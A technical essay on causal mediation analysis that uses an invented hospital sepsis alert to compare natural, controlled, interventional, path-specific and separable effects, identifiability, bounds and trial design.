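- antibiotics = *f*(bedside)
- fluids = *f*(bedside\*)
- vigilance = *f*(no alert)
- survival = *f*(antibiotics, fluids\*, vigilance\*)

Each *f* stands for a different function, the chance terms are left out, and an asterisk marks the value a variable would have had without the alert. If the clinician reaches a patient early only because of the alert, the clinician is at the bedside in the equation for antibiotics but absent in the equation for fluids.

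Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, define effects of this kind by nesting potential outcomes inside each other. In their style, with *A*, *B* and *F* for antibiotics, bedside and fluids, the patient's outcome is

*Y*(*A*(*B*(1)), *F*(*B*(0)), *V*(0))

The clinician's presence appears once as *B*(1) and once as *B*(0), which makes the effect especially hard to estimate. Pearl found that in a graph of the same kind, even having no hidden confounding was not enough to estimate it.

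When no variable has a double role, the definition gives the natural effect again. If we leave fluids out and switch off only the link from the alert to vigilance, mortality falls by 0.36 points.

### Why the parts are not shares

The same definitions apply to the side channel, with antibiotics now held fixed. If antibiotics stay at their no-alert level, the rise in vigilance lowers mortality by 1.20 percentage points, from 11.40% to 10.20%. If antibiotics are at their deployed level, it lowers mortality by 1.12 points, from 11.04% to 9.92%.

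| Fall in mortality, in percentage points | Designed pathway | Side channel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other route stays as it was without the alert | 0.36 | 1.20 | 1.56 |
| The other route stays as it is with the alert | 0.28 | 1.12 | 1.40 |

Neither row adds up to the total effect of 1.48. The diagonals do:

- 0.36 + 1.12 = 1.48
- 0.28 + 1.20 = 1.48

The sums on the diagonals correspond to the two orders in which the changes could happen. The ward could get the extra antibiotics first and then the extra vigilance, or the reverse. Whichever change comes second achieves less.

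The rows don't add up to the total because of the overlap that the 2*av* term in the mortality formula represents. Without that term, the designed pathway's effect would be 0.40 points under every definition, and each row would add up. With it, the rows add up to 2 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.08 points more or less than the total, which is 8 deaths among 10,000 patients. If neither change harms anyone, at least 8 of the prevented deaths would have been prevented by either change alone.

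Pearl states as a general theorem that the total effect of switching a system on equals the natural effect of switching it on along one route minus the natural effect of switching it off along the other. For the alert, switching on through antibiotics changes mortality by −0.36, and switching off through vigilance changes it by +1.12, so the total is −0.36 − 1.12 = −1.48. In linear models, switching off is the exact reverse of switching on, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

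Weinberger calls the two kinds of effect sufficient and necessary. A sufficient effect is what a change would achieve if it passed along one pathway while everything else stayed at its default. A necessary effect is what would be lost if that pathway alone went back to its default. A hospital considering buying a version of the alert that nurses will not notice should look at the sufficient effect of the designed pathway, which is 0.36. A hospital that already has the alert, and wants to know what it would lose if the warnings broke down while staff stayed vigilant, should look at the necessary effect, which is 0.28.

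Adding two sufficient effects can count the same benefit twice. In the extreme case, either antibiotics or vigilance alone would save a patient, so each route has a sufficient effect of one life and the sum is two lives, although only one patient was saved. The sum can also be too low. If a patient needs both, each route has a sufficient effect of zero, although the alert saves him.

This is why Weinberger warns against treating such effects as independent contributions, because the contributions of interacting routes can't be fully separated. Each effect describes what would happen in a hypothetical ward, and that description can be true even if the effect isn't a share of the total.

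An auditor who writes "24% of the effect was intended" could therefore mislead readers. The figure comes from dividing 0.36 by 1.48, but dividing 0.28 by 1.48 gives 19%, and the two controlled effects give 27% and 14%. All four are correct calculations from the same ward. A reader will probably think that 24% of the prevented deaths belong to the designed pathway and the other 76% to the side channel, but this is true only if we count the change in antibiotics before the change in vigilance. It would be better to write: "Had the alert changed antibiotics and left vigilance alone, mortality would have fallen by 0.36 points instead of 1.48." This is longer, but it states the comparison, so a vendor and a buyer can't interpret it differently.

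Percentages become even stranger when the pathways have opposite effects. If antibiotics lower mortality by 0.36 points and false alarms raise it by 0.30, the total effect is a fall of 0.06 points, and the designed pathway accounts for "600%" of it.

One way to make the parts add up is the three-term division that Steen and Vansteelandt describe, in which the interaction has its own term. For the alert, this gives 0.36 for antibiotics alone, 1.20 for vigilance alone and −0.08 for the overlap. Reporting three terms is more honest than reporting two, but it doesn't settle who should get credit for the overlap. The parties could split it evenly, giving 0.32 for antibiotics and 1.16 for vigilance, but nothing about the ward makes an even split more justified than any other.

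Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Non-Parametric Path Analysis in Structural Causal Models*, object that effects cannot show which path is stronger if they don't sum to the total. They propose dividing the covariance of cause and outcome, a measure of how the two vary together, into terms for the separate paths. These terms do add up, but to build them the analyst must choose an order for the paths, so she again has to decide whether antibiotics or vigilance comes first.

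The term "natural indirect effect" has two meanings. Pearl uses it for the effect with the rest of the system held in the reference condition, which would be 1.20 for the side channel. Miles uses it for the effect with the system running, which is 1.12, as do Steen and Vansteelandt. Two consultants could correctly report different natural indirect effects for the same alert, so a report should print the formula.

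### An effect through vigilance that reaches no patient

Interventional effects can also fail a test that Miles proposes for any measure of an effect through a mediator. Under this test, the sharp null criterion, the measure should be zero if the system changes nobody's outcome through the mediator. Natural effects pass because they are averages of individual effects, which are all zero in this case.

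In a second imaginary ward, half the patients are frail and half are robust, and the hospital keeps no record of which are which. Staff watch every frail patient closely whether or not the alert is running. They watch the robust patients closely only when it is running, and this doesn't affect those patients' survival. The alert has no effect on antibiotics in this ward.

| Patients | Vigilant staff without the alert | Vigilant staff with the alert | Mortality under vigilant staff | Mortality under ordinary staff |
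|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail (50%) | All | All | 10% | 14% |
| Robust (50%) | None | All | 6% | 6% |

Mortality is 8% with or without the alert. The alert doesn't change the care of frail patients, and the change it makes to the care of robust patients doesn't affect their survival, so the side channel doesn't affect whether any patient lives or dies.

The interventional effect replaces each patient's own level of vigilance with a random draw. With the alert, every patient has vigilant staff, so the draw changes nothing and mortality is 8%. Without the alert, half of all patients have vigilant staff, so the draw assigns vigilant staff to half of the frail and half of the robust. Mortality among the frail becomes 12%, and overall mortality becomes 9%. The interventional effect through vigilance is therefore a fall in mortality of 1 percentage point, or 100 fewer deaths among 10,000 patients,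 even though the alert saved no one on this ward. The 100 deaths occur only under the random draw, which takes vigilant staff away from frail patients who would in fact have had them.

If the hospital had recorded frailty, the auditor could have held a separate lottery for each group, and the effect would have been zero. That would not work in Miles's own construction, where the trait that divides the two groups is visible only through a variable that the system also changes, so no record made beforehand would separate them. The interventional effect can still come close to 25 percentage points in either direction.

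Miles considers HIV patients in Nigeria on two drug regimens, and asks whether one regimen led to more treatment failures because patients adhered to it less well. The estimate was 0.14 percentage points and not statistically significant. Even if that were known to be the exact interventional effect, Miles argues, it would not by itself be evidence that adherence transmitted the regimen's effect in even one patient. *Interpretational errors in statistical causal inference* (2023) collects passages in which researchers introduce interventional effects as "analogues" of natural ones, a word that makes this misreading more likely.

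VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, two statisticians whom Miles quotes, expected such cases to arise only in "extremely unusual settings". The people whose mediator the system changes would have to be entirely different from the people for whom the mediator matters. Complete separation is probably rare, but partial separation seems quite likely on a hospital ward, because nurses already concentrate on the patients who need them most and any extra vigilance will go largely to the others. If vigilance cut the risk of robust patients by 1 point instead of zero, the two groups would overlap, but the interventional effect through vigilance would be 1.25 points, two and a half times the natural effect of 0.5. Miles also proves that ruling out complete separation does not guarantee that the interventional effect has the right sign, even when the true effects all go in one direction.

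Another reply is to add assumptions. An interventional effect passes Miles's test if, for example, vigilance brings the same average benefit in each group. That is a substantial assumption when the groups are frail and robust patients. Chen and Lin (2025), in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect*, compare several definitions and find that only the natural effect passes without additional assumptions. They regard it as the most fundamental for this reason, but accept that the assumptions needed to estimate it can't be tested.

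Researchers can also use an interventional effect without claiming that it describes a mechanism. Miles points out that it is a valid comparison of two policies, each of which assigns the mediator at random from a given distribution. *Targeting mediating mechanisms of social disparities with an interventional effects framework* (2024), a study of the gender pay gap in western Germany, similarly holds that the measure may still capture something of interest about a population, even if it does not show how the effect came about in individuals. This seems right for a hospital that sets staffing by roster. A manager can decide that 20% of beds will have extra nurses without knowing which patients will occupy them, so random assignment is a fair description of her policy.

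Finally, some statisticians have tried to change the lottery so that it passes the test. For a variable with a double role, like the clinician at the bedside, Díaz keeps the patient's own value on one of the variable's two routes and replaces it with a random draw from the same distribution on the other. The resulting effect along a path is zero whenever that path has no effect for anyone, but the path effects add up to the total effect only with an extra term for the double role.

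Although these effects pass the test, they can be unreliable for comparing pathways. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compares them with natural effects in 320 simulated settings, where a path could help some people and harm others. Depending on the scenario, the two kinds of effect had opposite signs in 5% to 43% of cases and ranked the paths differently in 15% to 56%. They are equal when the outcome model is linear and the variables on the paths do not interact. An auditor could therefore use Díaz's effects to check whether a side channel exists, but should be wary of using them to conclude that it matters more than the designed pathway.

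### Choosing a definition for the decision

Each definition describes a different hypothetical ward, so the auditor should pick the definition whose ward is closest to one that someone is considering creating. She should record her choice in the pathway statement before she learns that the developer gets credit for preventing 36 deaths under one definition and 20 under another.

Moving the system to another hospital takes the most care. The natural effect of 0.36 depends on how vigilant staff were at the first hospital, so it is the wrong number to use at a new one. The controlled effects are more useful because the new hospital can weight them by its own level of vigilance. If 90% of its patients have vigilant staff with or without the alert, the designed pathway will lower mortality there by 90% × 0.20 + 10% × 0.40 = 0.22 points. This assumes that the alert brings early antibiotics to an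 additional 10% of patients. If the new hospital already treats 95% of patients early, the alert can reach at most another 5%, and the reduction can be no more than 0.11 points.

| What will happen to the side channel | What the auditor needs to know | Definition to use | Fall in mortality for the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the same ward keeps or drops the whole system | What the system does by all routes | Total effect | 1.48 points |
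| A rule replaces it: the hospital requires close checks on every patient | What the alert adds once the rule is in force | Controlled effect with everybody vigilant | 0.20 |
| The vendor removes it: nurses no longer notice the alert | What the alert does if each patient's staff behave as they would without it | Natural effect, vigilance as without the alert | 0.36 |
| It stays as found: staff remain as vigilant as they have become | What the ward would lose if the warnings stopped | Natural effect, vigilance as with the alert | 0.28 |
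| A roster sets it: 20% of beds get extra nurses, whoever is in them | What the alert adds under that roster | Interventional effect | 0.36 |
| The system moves to a hospital where 90% of patients already have vigilant staff | What the designed pathway will do there | Controlled effects at each level, weighted by the new hospital's shares | 0.22 |
| It shares a variable with the designed pathway, as fluids do with antibiotics | What the chosen links transmit by themselves | Path-specific effect | Requires death rates with and without early fluids |

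## When data can reveal the split

We could calculate every effect in the invented hospital because we had made up the mortality formula. A real auditor has only records, so she must first determine whether the effect she wants to measure is identifiable. An effect is identifiable if records from an unlimited number of patients, together with stated assumptions, would leave only one possible value for it. Enrolling more patients makes the estimate of an identifiable effect more precise, but it can't make an effect identifiable.

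Suppose a trial decides by coin flip which sepsis patients have the alert. That makes the total effect identifiable. The natural effect of the designed pathway also depends on mortality on a hypothetical ward, where the alert runs but each patient's staff are as they would have been without it. The mediation formula estimates this by combining death rates from one arm of the trial with shares from the other:

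E[*Y*(1, *V*(0))] = sum over *v* of E[*Y* | alert, *V* = *v*] × P(*V* = *v* | no alert)

When the alert is running in the invented hospital, 11.6% of patients under ordinary staff and 8.8% under vigilant staff die. Without the alert, 80% of patients have ordinary staff and 20% have vigilant staff. The formula gives 80% × 11.6% + 20% × 8.8% = 11.04%, which is correct.

It is correct only because vigilance in that hospital is unrelated to how ill a patient is. On a real ward, nurses choose whom to watch even when a coin flip determines which patients have the alert, so vigilance may depend on illness.

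### Sequential ignorability

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, set out what has to be true for the formula to work. Let *T* be 1 if the alert is running and 0 if it isn't, let *X* be the characteristics that the hospital recorded beforehand, and read ⊥ as "is independent of". Sequential ignorability consists of two conditions, which must hold for all values of *t*, *t*′ and *v*:

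- {*Y*(*t*′, *v*), *V*(*t*)} ⊥ *T* | *X*
- *Y*(*t*′, *v*) ⊥ *V*(*t*) | *T* = *t*, *X*

The first condition is that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those with the alert would not have fared differently from the others, or had different staff, under the same conditions. Randomising the alert guarantees this. The second condition is that, among patients in the same arm with the same recorded characteristics, vigilant staff are distributed as if at random, so that patients who have them are neither more nor less likely to die for other reasons. The trial doesn't guarantee this, and Imai and colleagues point out that even a randomised experiment can't test it directly.

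In one experiment, researchers showed 136 students one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report treated the rally as a free speech issue and the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the second report rated public order as more important and seemed less tolerant of the Klan. But the researchers randomised only the reports, and the students' attitudes could also have depended on their politics. Whichever report they saw, conservative students may have cared more about order and sometimes sympathised more with groups like the Klan. That would make concern for order look less damaging to tolerance than it is, and so hide some of the effect the report had by raising that concern.

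An unmeasured common cause can also make a pathway seem to exist when it doesn't. On another imaginary ward, neither the alert nor vigilance affects anyone's survival. Survival depends on whether the shift has enough doctors, which the hospital didn't record. Nurses on well-staffed shifts also have more time to be vigilant.

| Shift | Share of patients | Vigilant staff without the alert | Vigilant staff with the alert | Mortality |
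|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well staffed | 50% | 30% | 80% | 8% |
| Short-staffed | 50% | 10% | 40% | 14% |

Mortality is 11% with or without the alert. In the arm with the alert, two-thirds of the patients under vigilant staff are on well-staffed shifts, and 10% of them die. Only a quarter of the other patients are on such shifts, and 12.5% of them die. Vigilance therefore seems to save lives. The mediation formula gives 80% × 12.5 + 20% × 10 = 12%, so an auditor who trusted it would conclude that the alert raises mortality by 1 point through the designed pathway and lowers it by 1 point through vigilance. She could easily believe this because two pathways sometimes do cancel out, but neither effect is real here.

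If the hospital had recorded staffing, she could have removed both pathways by comparing patients on the same kind of shift. On a ward where nurses watch the sickest patients most closely, the error would be in the opposite direction, and close watching would appear to harm patients.

### An assumption about two worlds at once

A hospital could remove the common causes by assigning vigilant nurses by lottery as well as the alert. That would reveal every controlled effect, but the natural effect would still need another assumption. The second condition above has to hold even when *t* and *t*′ differ. With *t*′ = 1 and *t* = 0, it implies

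*Y*(1, *v*) ⊥ *V*(0)

Cross-world independence means that knowing how vigilant a patient's staff would have been without the alert does not help us predict whether the patient would survive with the alert and any given level of vigilance.

A trial cannot check this because it observes *V*(0) only in patients without the alert and *Y*(1, *v*) only in patients with it. The only exception would be a trial that observed a patient in one condition, restored everything to its original state and then observed the same patient in the other. That might be feasible for a headache pill, but not when the outcome is death.

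The cross-world independence assumption can fail even when the mediator and the outcome have no hidden common cause within either arm of a study. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, imagine a study of whether knee replacement improves quality of life by helping people walk faster. Some people carry a gene that damages the knee joint and slows them down. Without surgery, the gene affects quality of life only through walking speed. Surgery replaces the joint, so the gene no longer affects speed, but the gene also makes surgical scars heal badly, which lowers quality of life. The gene is therefore not a common cause of speed and quality of life in either group, but the people who would walk slowly without surgery are also those who would fare worse with it.

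No one has found a gene with exactly these properties. Andrews and Didelez simulated the example under 327,680 combinations of settings they considered plausible. When the outcome was either good or poor quality of life, the mediation formula was wrong by at most about 4 percentage points. An error of that size can be a large part of a small effect. In one case, the true direct effect was −5.5 points and the formula gave −1.7.

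### The dispute over cross-world independence

Pearl accepts the assumption because it follows from a structural causal model. Suppose the model has these equations:

- *V* = *f*(*T*, *ε*<sub>V</sub>)
- *Y* = *g*(*T*, *V*, *ε*<sub>Y</sub>)

The chance terms *ε*<sub>V</sub> and *ε*<sub>Y</sub> stand for everything the model leaves out, and they keep the same values for a patient whether or not the alert is running. *V*(0) then varies between patients only because of *ε*<sub>V</sub>, and *Y*(1, *v*) only because of *ε*<sub>Y</sub>. If the two chance terms are independent, so are *V*(0) and *Y*(1, *v*). On this view, an auditor has to judge a fact about how the ward works, namely whether anything outside the model affects both vigilance and survival, rather than guess about incompatible worlds.

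The statisticians Robins and Richardson object that independence of the chance terms is a stronger assumption than it looks. Their own model assumes independence only within a single world, for instance between *V*(1) and *Y*(1, *v*), so an experiment could in principle refute the assumption. The knee example satisfies all of their conditions and still violates Pearl's. They also reject the natural effect, because nobody can describe a procedure that would give each patient the staff they would have had in a world that didn't happen. In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020), Robins, Richardson and Shpitser keep to the principle "no causation without manipulation" and prefer effects that a future trial could measure by switching parts of the treatment separately.

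Díaz notes that many philosophers and statisticians dispute this principle, since a measure can describe how an outcome came about without recommending an action. Andrews and Didelez accept both criticisms of natural effects but still find the effects useful. Pearl's derivation is valid, and the disagreement is about whether its premise is justified. For an auditor, the objection matters most when a payment depends on the answer. A vendor and a buyer who disagree about cross-world independence can't settle it by collecting more data.

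Nobody would need to know about *V*(0) if early antibiotics changed each patient's outcome by the same amount whether or not the staff were vigilant, because the natural effect would then equal the controlled effect. This isn't the case in the invented hospital, because the two routes overlap.

### The recanting witness

Even an auditor who accepts Pearl's model can't always separate the pathways. Suppose the alert works by making staff aware that a patient may have sepsis, and awareness leads both to antibiotics and to better care in general. The developer designed only the first route:

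- Designed: alert → staff awareness → antibiotics → survival
- Excluded: alert → staff awareness → other care → survival

Awareness has the same double role here as the clinician at the bedside, who could start both antibiotics and fluids. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when experiments can reveal a path-specific effect. A variable other than the system itself is a recanting witness if it meets three conditions:

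- A chosen path leads from the system to the variable.
- A chosen path leads from the variable to the outcome.
- An excluded path also leads from the variable to the outcome.

Awareness meets all three conditions, so it is a recanting witness. The name refers to a witness in court who changes her story, because awareness must take one value for antibiotics and another for other care. Avin and colleagues proved that if a graph has a recanting witness, no set of experiments can identify the path-specific effect. If it has none, experiments can, provided that no hidden variable affects two or more variables in the graph.

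A numerical example illustrates the problem. Suppose aware staff always give early antibiotics and better general care, while other staff give neither. Mortality is 14% with neither, 10% with either one alone and 8% with both. The alert raises the share of patients for whom staff are aware from 20% to 60%. Staff who were aware without the alert may all stay aware with it, or they may come to rely on the software while others begin to pay attention. The table applies to a hypothetical ward where antibiotics depend on awareness with the alert and other care depends on awareness without it.

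| When the patient's staff are aware | Care on the hypothetical ward | Mortality | Share of patients if nobody relaxes | Share if watchful staff relax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With and without the alert | Antibiotics and other care | 8% | 20% | 0% |
| Only with the alert | Antibiotics | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Only without the alert | Other care | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| Never | Neither | 14% | 40% | 20% |

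Mortality without the alert is 12.8% in both cases. On the hypothetical ward it is 11.2% if nobody relaxes and 10.8% if the watchful staff relax, so the designed pathway lowers mortality by either 1.6 or 2.0 points. Every experiment would give the same results in both cases, even if the experimenter could set awareness, antibiotics and other care. Avin and colleagues built their proof on a similar pair of models. The two models predict the same results for every experiment, but the probability of the outcome is 1 in one model and 5/6 in the other.

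Extra assumptions can determine the answer. If the alert never makes anyone less aware, the answer is 1.6. It would also be 1.6 in both cases if the benefits of the two kinds of care simply added up, so that mortality with both was 6%. This is why linear models are an exception to the criterion.

A different design avoids the problem:

- Designed: alert → message to the doctor → antibiotics → survival
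- Excluded: alert → shared display → staff awareness → other care → survival

Here the routes separate at the alert, so no later variable lies on both. Avin and colleagues show that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one that excludes only links leaving the system. A developer who wants credit for a pathway therefore has a reason to give it its own link out of the system from the start.

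The wording of the pathway statement can also create a witness. Suppose we add a link from vigilance to antibiotics in the invented hospital, because vigilant nurses would probably notice sepsis sooner. If the statement excludes everything that passes through vigilance, the auditor only needs to switch off the link from the alert to vigilance, and there is no witness. If the statement includes the antibiotics that vigilant nurses prompt but excludes the benefits of their other checks, vigilance becomes a witness.

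The problem is common outside hospitals too. Steen and Vansteelandt describe a trial that invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and sent 552 others a booklet, to see whether finding work would reduce depression. The workshops may also have raised people's confidence, which could help them find work and lift their mood whether or not they found it. If so, confidence is a witness, and measuring it doesn't solve the problem.

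A witness prevents separation only for the paths that run through it. Le and colleagues consider a graph with a witness and one further mediator, which has four paths from treatment to outcome. Experiments can still identify the separate effects of the two paths that avoid the witness, but only the combined effect of the two that pass through it. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) addresses the harder case in which the witness is not recorded.

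Later papers don't all state the criterion the same way. In Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), a misplaced "not" reverses it, so that, as written, an effect is unidentifiable only if there is no witness. In *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014), Ogburn and VanderWeele give the three conditions correctly but say that a graph meets the criterion when it has no witness, whereas Avin and colleagues say that a graph meets it when it has one.

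### How wide a bound can be

Data that can't identify an effect may still rule out some values. Suppose the auditor of the invented hospital trusts the death rates in each group but doesn't want to assume cross-world independence. With the alert, 11.6% of patients would die under ordinary staff, and without it, 80% would have ordinary staff. These two sets of patients might not overlap at all, or the first might lie entirely within the second. The same is true of the 8.8% who would die under vigilant staff with the alert and the 20% who would have vigilant staff without it. Mortality on the hypothetical ward could therefore be anything from 0% to 11.6% + 8.8% = 20.4%.

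Without the alert, mortality is 11.4%. The designed pathway could thus lower mortality by as much as 11.4 percentage points or raise it by as much as 9.0. Among 10,000 patients, it might prevent as many as 1,140 deaths or cause as many as 900. The estimate that relies on cross-world independence is 36 deaths prevented. Even unlimited records would not narrow this range.

The range narrows a great deal if we assume, plausibly, that at a given level of vigilance the alert never kills a patient who would otherwise have survived. Among 10,000 patients, the alert would save 40 if all had ordinary staff and 20 if all had vigilant staff. Anyone saved on the hypothetical ward must belong to one of these groups, so the designed pathway prevents between 0 and 60 deaths. The auditor can't check this assumption patient by patient either, but doctors can at least discuss how often an unnecessary antibiotic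 kills someone.

Real trials produce similarly wide ranges. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (Breum, Didelez and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses a trial in which infants either ate or avoided peanuts. Allergy was 11.8 percentage points more common among those who avoided them. By the standard estimate, 6.6 of these points came through routes other than a particular change in the infants' antibodies. Randomisation alone implies only that the effect through these other routes lies between −32.2 and 41.3 points. Assuming also that antibody levels and allergy have no hidden common cause narrows the range to between just below zero and about 25 points.

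Breum and colleagues recommend publishing the estimate with both ranges, which shows readers how much each assumption contributes. They also found that randomisation alone gives the same range for natural effects as for the effects of separate treatment components that Robins and Richardson prefer. So when hidden common causes are likely, avoiding cross-world quantities doesn't by itself make existing data more informative.

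### Sensitivity analysis

Bounds allow for every possible violation of an assumption, including absurd ones. A sensitivity analysis measures how large a violation would have to be to change the conclusion. In many such analyses, the analyst assumes an unmeasured common cause, varies its strength and recalculates the effect each time. In 2020, Andrews and Didelez knew of no sensitivity analysis for cross-world violations like the one in the knee example.

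In the invented hospital, one unknown number covers both problems. Assume that no patient loses vigilant staff because of the alert. Then 40% of patients have vigilant staff only because of the alert, and the side channel's effect is 40% of the average benefit of vigilance to these patients, which is the unknown number. The designed pathway accounts for the rest of the 1.48 points. Comparing death rates within the alert arm suggests an average benefit of 11.6 − 8.8 = 2.8 points, but the auditor can try other values.

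| True benefit of vigilance for these patients | Fall in mortality through the side channel | Fall through the designed pathway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 1.48 |
| 1.8 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 2.8 | 1.12 | 0.36 |
| 3.7 | 1.48 | 0 |

If vigilance actually saves 3.7 points rather than 2.8, the designed pathway has no effect. The estimate could easily be that far off if nurses watch sicker patients more closely, because this would make vigilance look less useful than it is. The developer's claim is therefore fragile. The claim that the side channel matters is more robust, because it would be false only if vigilance had no benefit.

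### Effects that data can reveal

Another response is to find conditions under which the cross-world quantity becomes an ordinary one. In *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, Nabi and Benkeser (2026) do this with a susceptibility marker, a characteristic fixed in advance that determines what a person's mediator would be in the reference condition. In a vaccine trial, for example, the marker would identify the people who would catch the infection if unvaccinated.

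On a ward, the marker might be the patient's bed. Suppose a fifth of the beds are in a high-observation bay where staff are always vigilant, and staff elsewhere are vigilant only when the alert is running. The bed then reveals *V*(0) even for patients who have the alert. Mortality on the hypothetical ward becomes a weighted average of two death rates with the alert running, with a weight of 20% on the rate for bay patients under vigilant staff and 80% on the rate for other patients under ordinary staff. The auditor still has to estimate the second rate from patients outside the bay whose staff remained ordinary, but this requires assumptions about one world only. Records could also show that the marker is invalid, for instance if some bay patients had inattentive staff. Nabi and Benkeser don't claim that their conditions are plausible in most settings.

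Díaz instead changes the information that passes along a link. He bases this on audit studies, in which researchers send employers similar job applications under names that suggest different races. This changes what the employer learns without changing the applicants. In the awareness example, his method would let other care follow the staff's own awareness without the alert. Antibiotics would follow a level of awareness drawn at random, first from the levels found with the alert and then from those found without it. Data can reveal the resulting difference in mortality because it is 1.44 points whether or not the watchful staff relax. However, this differs from both candidates for the path-specific effect, 1.6 and 2.0. *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) also defines effects that remain identifiable when there is a witness. It criticizes the usual definition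 because recording one more variable can make an identifiable effect unidentifiable.

Measuring an earlier variable is sometimes enough to reveal the split. Steen and Vansteelandt show that if the treatment affects a mediator only through some earlier variable, and that variable affects the outcome only through the mediator, the earlier variable can stand in for the mediator. Suppose the alert makes nurses more vigilant only because they see its shared display, and random faults leave the display dark on some shifts. The auditor can then compare shifts with and without a working display while the alert runs. She doesn't need to know why some nurses are more vigilant than others, because those reasons don't affect whether the display works.

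## Experiments that switch channels on and off

An auditor can switch off a display on randomly chosen wards, without waiting for it to fail, and see how patients fare when the alert runs without it. Robins and Richardson turned this idea into a general method in 2010 by splitting a treatment into components that each act through a different pathway. A separable effect is the effect of switching on one component while the others stay as they are.

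### Splitting a treatment into components

The standard example is a thought experiment of Pearl's, which *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery* (2025) recounts. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the rest of the smoke causes them only in other ways. To find the natural effect of smoking through those other ways, we need to know how many heart attacks people would have if they smoked but kept the blood pressure they would have had as non-smokers. This is a cross-world quantity, but people who smoked nicotine-free cigarettes would be in exactly that position. If *M* is blood pressure, *n* is nicotine and *o* is everything else in the smoke, then

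E[*Y*(smoking, *M*(not smoking))] = E[*Y*(*n* = 0, *o* = 1)]

A trial could measure the right-hand side by giving people nicotine-free cigarettes, without having to set anyone's blood pressure. As Robins, Richardson and Shpitser argue in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, the method requires only that changing each component makes practical sense.

Some drugs can be split in roughly this way. *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events* (Stensrud, Young and colleagues, 2020) considers an oestrogen that doctors have given to men with prostate cancer. It slows the cancer by suppressing testosterone, but it also promotes blood clots, which kill some patients. A man who dies of a clot can't later die of cancer, so the drug may seem to prevent cancer deaths partly because it kills patients first. Removing the testicles stops testosterone without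 adding oestrogen, so it resembles the anticancer component alone. Giving the drug together with testosterone would resemble the clotting component alone.

The effects of statins are much harder to separate. Statins lower cholesterol, which protects the heart and may also protect the brain from dementia. To separate these two effects, Stensrud and colleagues have to imagine an implant that carries cholesterol past the brain's small blood vessels.

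Software is usually easier to separate into parts than a drug. The developer of a sepsis alert can switch off either its messages or its display on a single ward and restore it the next day. The developer can also build combinations that nobody would buy, such as a display with a notice that software is monitoring every patient but no names of patients at risk. Surgeons, by contrast, cannot operate without anaesthesia to learn what the surgery and the anaesthesia each contribute.

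### A two-by-two trial of the alert

In a talk in 2016, Robins described separable effects as the results of a trial with four arms, one for each combination of two components. For the sepsis alert, the components could be:

- Patient messages, which warn the treating doctor about a particular patient
- Visible presence, a display that reminds staff that the software is scoring everyone, without identifying anyone

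Suppose the messages affect only antibiotics and the display affects only vigilance. The last column of the table gives the number of patients each arm would need for an 80% chance of detecting its difference from the arm with neither component, at the usual 5% significance level.

| Arm | Early antibiotics | Vigilant staff | Mortality | Patients needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 20% | 11.40% | – |
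| Patient messages only | 60% | 20% | 11.04% | about 120,000 |
| Visible presence only | 50% | 60% | 10.20% | about 10,500 |
| Both | 60% | 60% | 9.92% | about 6,800 |

The mortality figures are the same as before, but all four wards now exist, including the two that were hypothetical. The hospital can therefore count the deaths in each. The messages lower mortality by 0.36 percentage points without the display and by 0.28 points with it, which are the two natural effects of the designed pathway. The auditor doesn't need the mediation formula or a record of everything that makes nurses vigilant. Andrews and Didelez explain that hidden common causes are an obstacle to estimating separable effects only when everyone gets either the whole treatment or none of it.

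The difficulty is the number of patients. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the death rates in two arms, each arm needs about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

patients. Because the difference is squared, an effect a quarter of the size takes about 16 times as many patients to detect. The effect of the messages alone is roughly a quarter of the total effect, so a trial large enough to show that the alert saves lives would be far too small to show that its messages do.

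Using all four arms helps only a little. The hospital could average the messages' effect over wards with and without the display, which gives 0.32 points, but it would still need about 73,000 patients per arm to detect that effect. It would need about 4.7 million patients per arm to detect the overlap between the two components, which is the 0.08-point difference between the messages' effects in the two kinds of ward (0.36 and 0.28).

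These figures also depend on patients' outcomes being independent, but patients on the same ward share staff. Everybody on a ward can see the display, so the hospital has to assign it to whole wards. This multiplies the required number of patients by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of patients per ward and *ρ* measures how alike outcomes are within a ward. With 50 patients per ward and a *ρ* of 0.01, the required number rises from 6,800 to about 10,100. The hospital could assign messages patient by patient, but a doctor who learns something from one patient's message may apply it to another patient.

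Measuring the mediator instead of deaths makes the trial cheap enough for the hospital. The trial then needs only about 385 patients per arm to detect a rise in early antibiotics from 50% to 60%, again ignoring clustering. The auditor can multiply the measured rise by the benefit of early antibiotics found in other research. This assumes that patients who get early antibiotics because of a message benefit as much as the patients in that research.

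### When a component leaks

Switching on one component may also activate a channel that was meant to stay off. Doctors who get messages will talk to nurses about them, and the nurses will realise that software is monitoring the ward even if there is no display. Suppose this raises the share of patients under vigilant staff from 20% to 30% in the messages-only arm. Mortality in that arm would then be 10.76% instead of 11.04%, and the messages would prevent 64 deaths among 10,000 patients instead of 36. The trial's estimate of 64 would be correct, but the developer would be wrong to attribute all 64 to earlier antibiotics.

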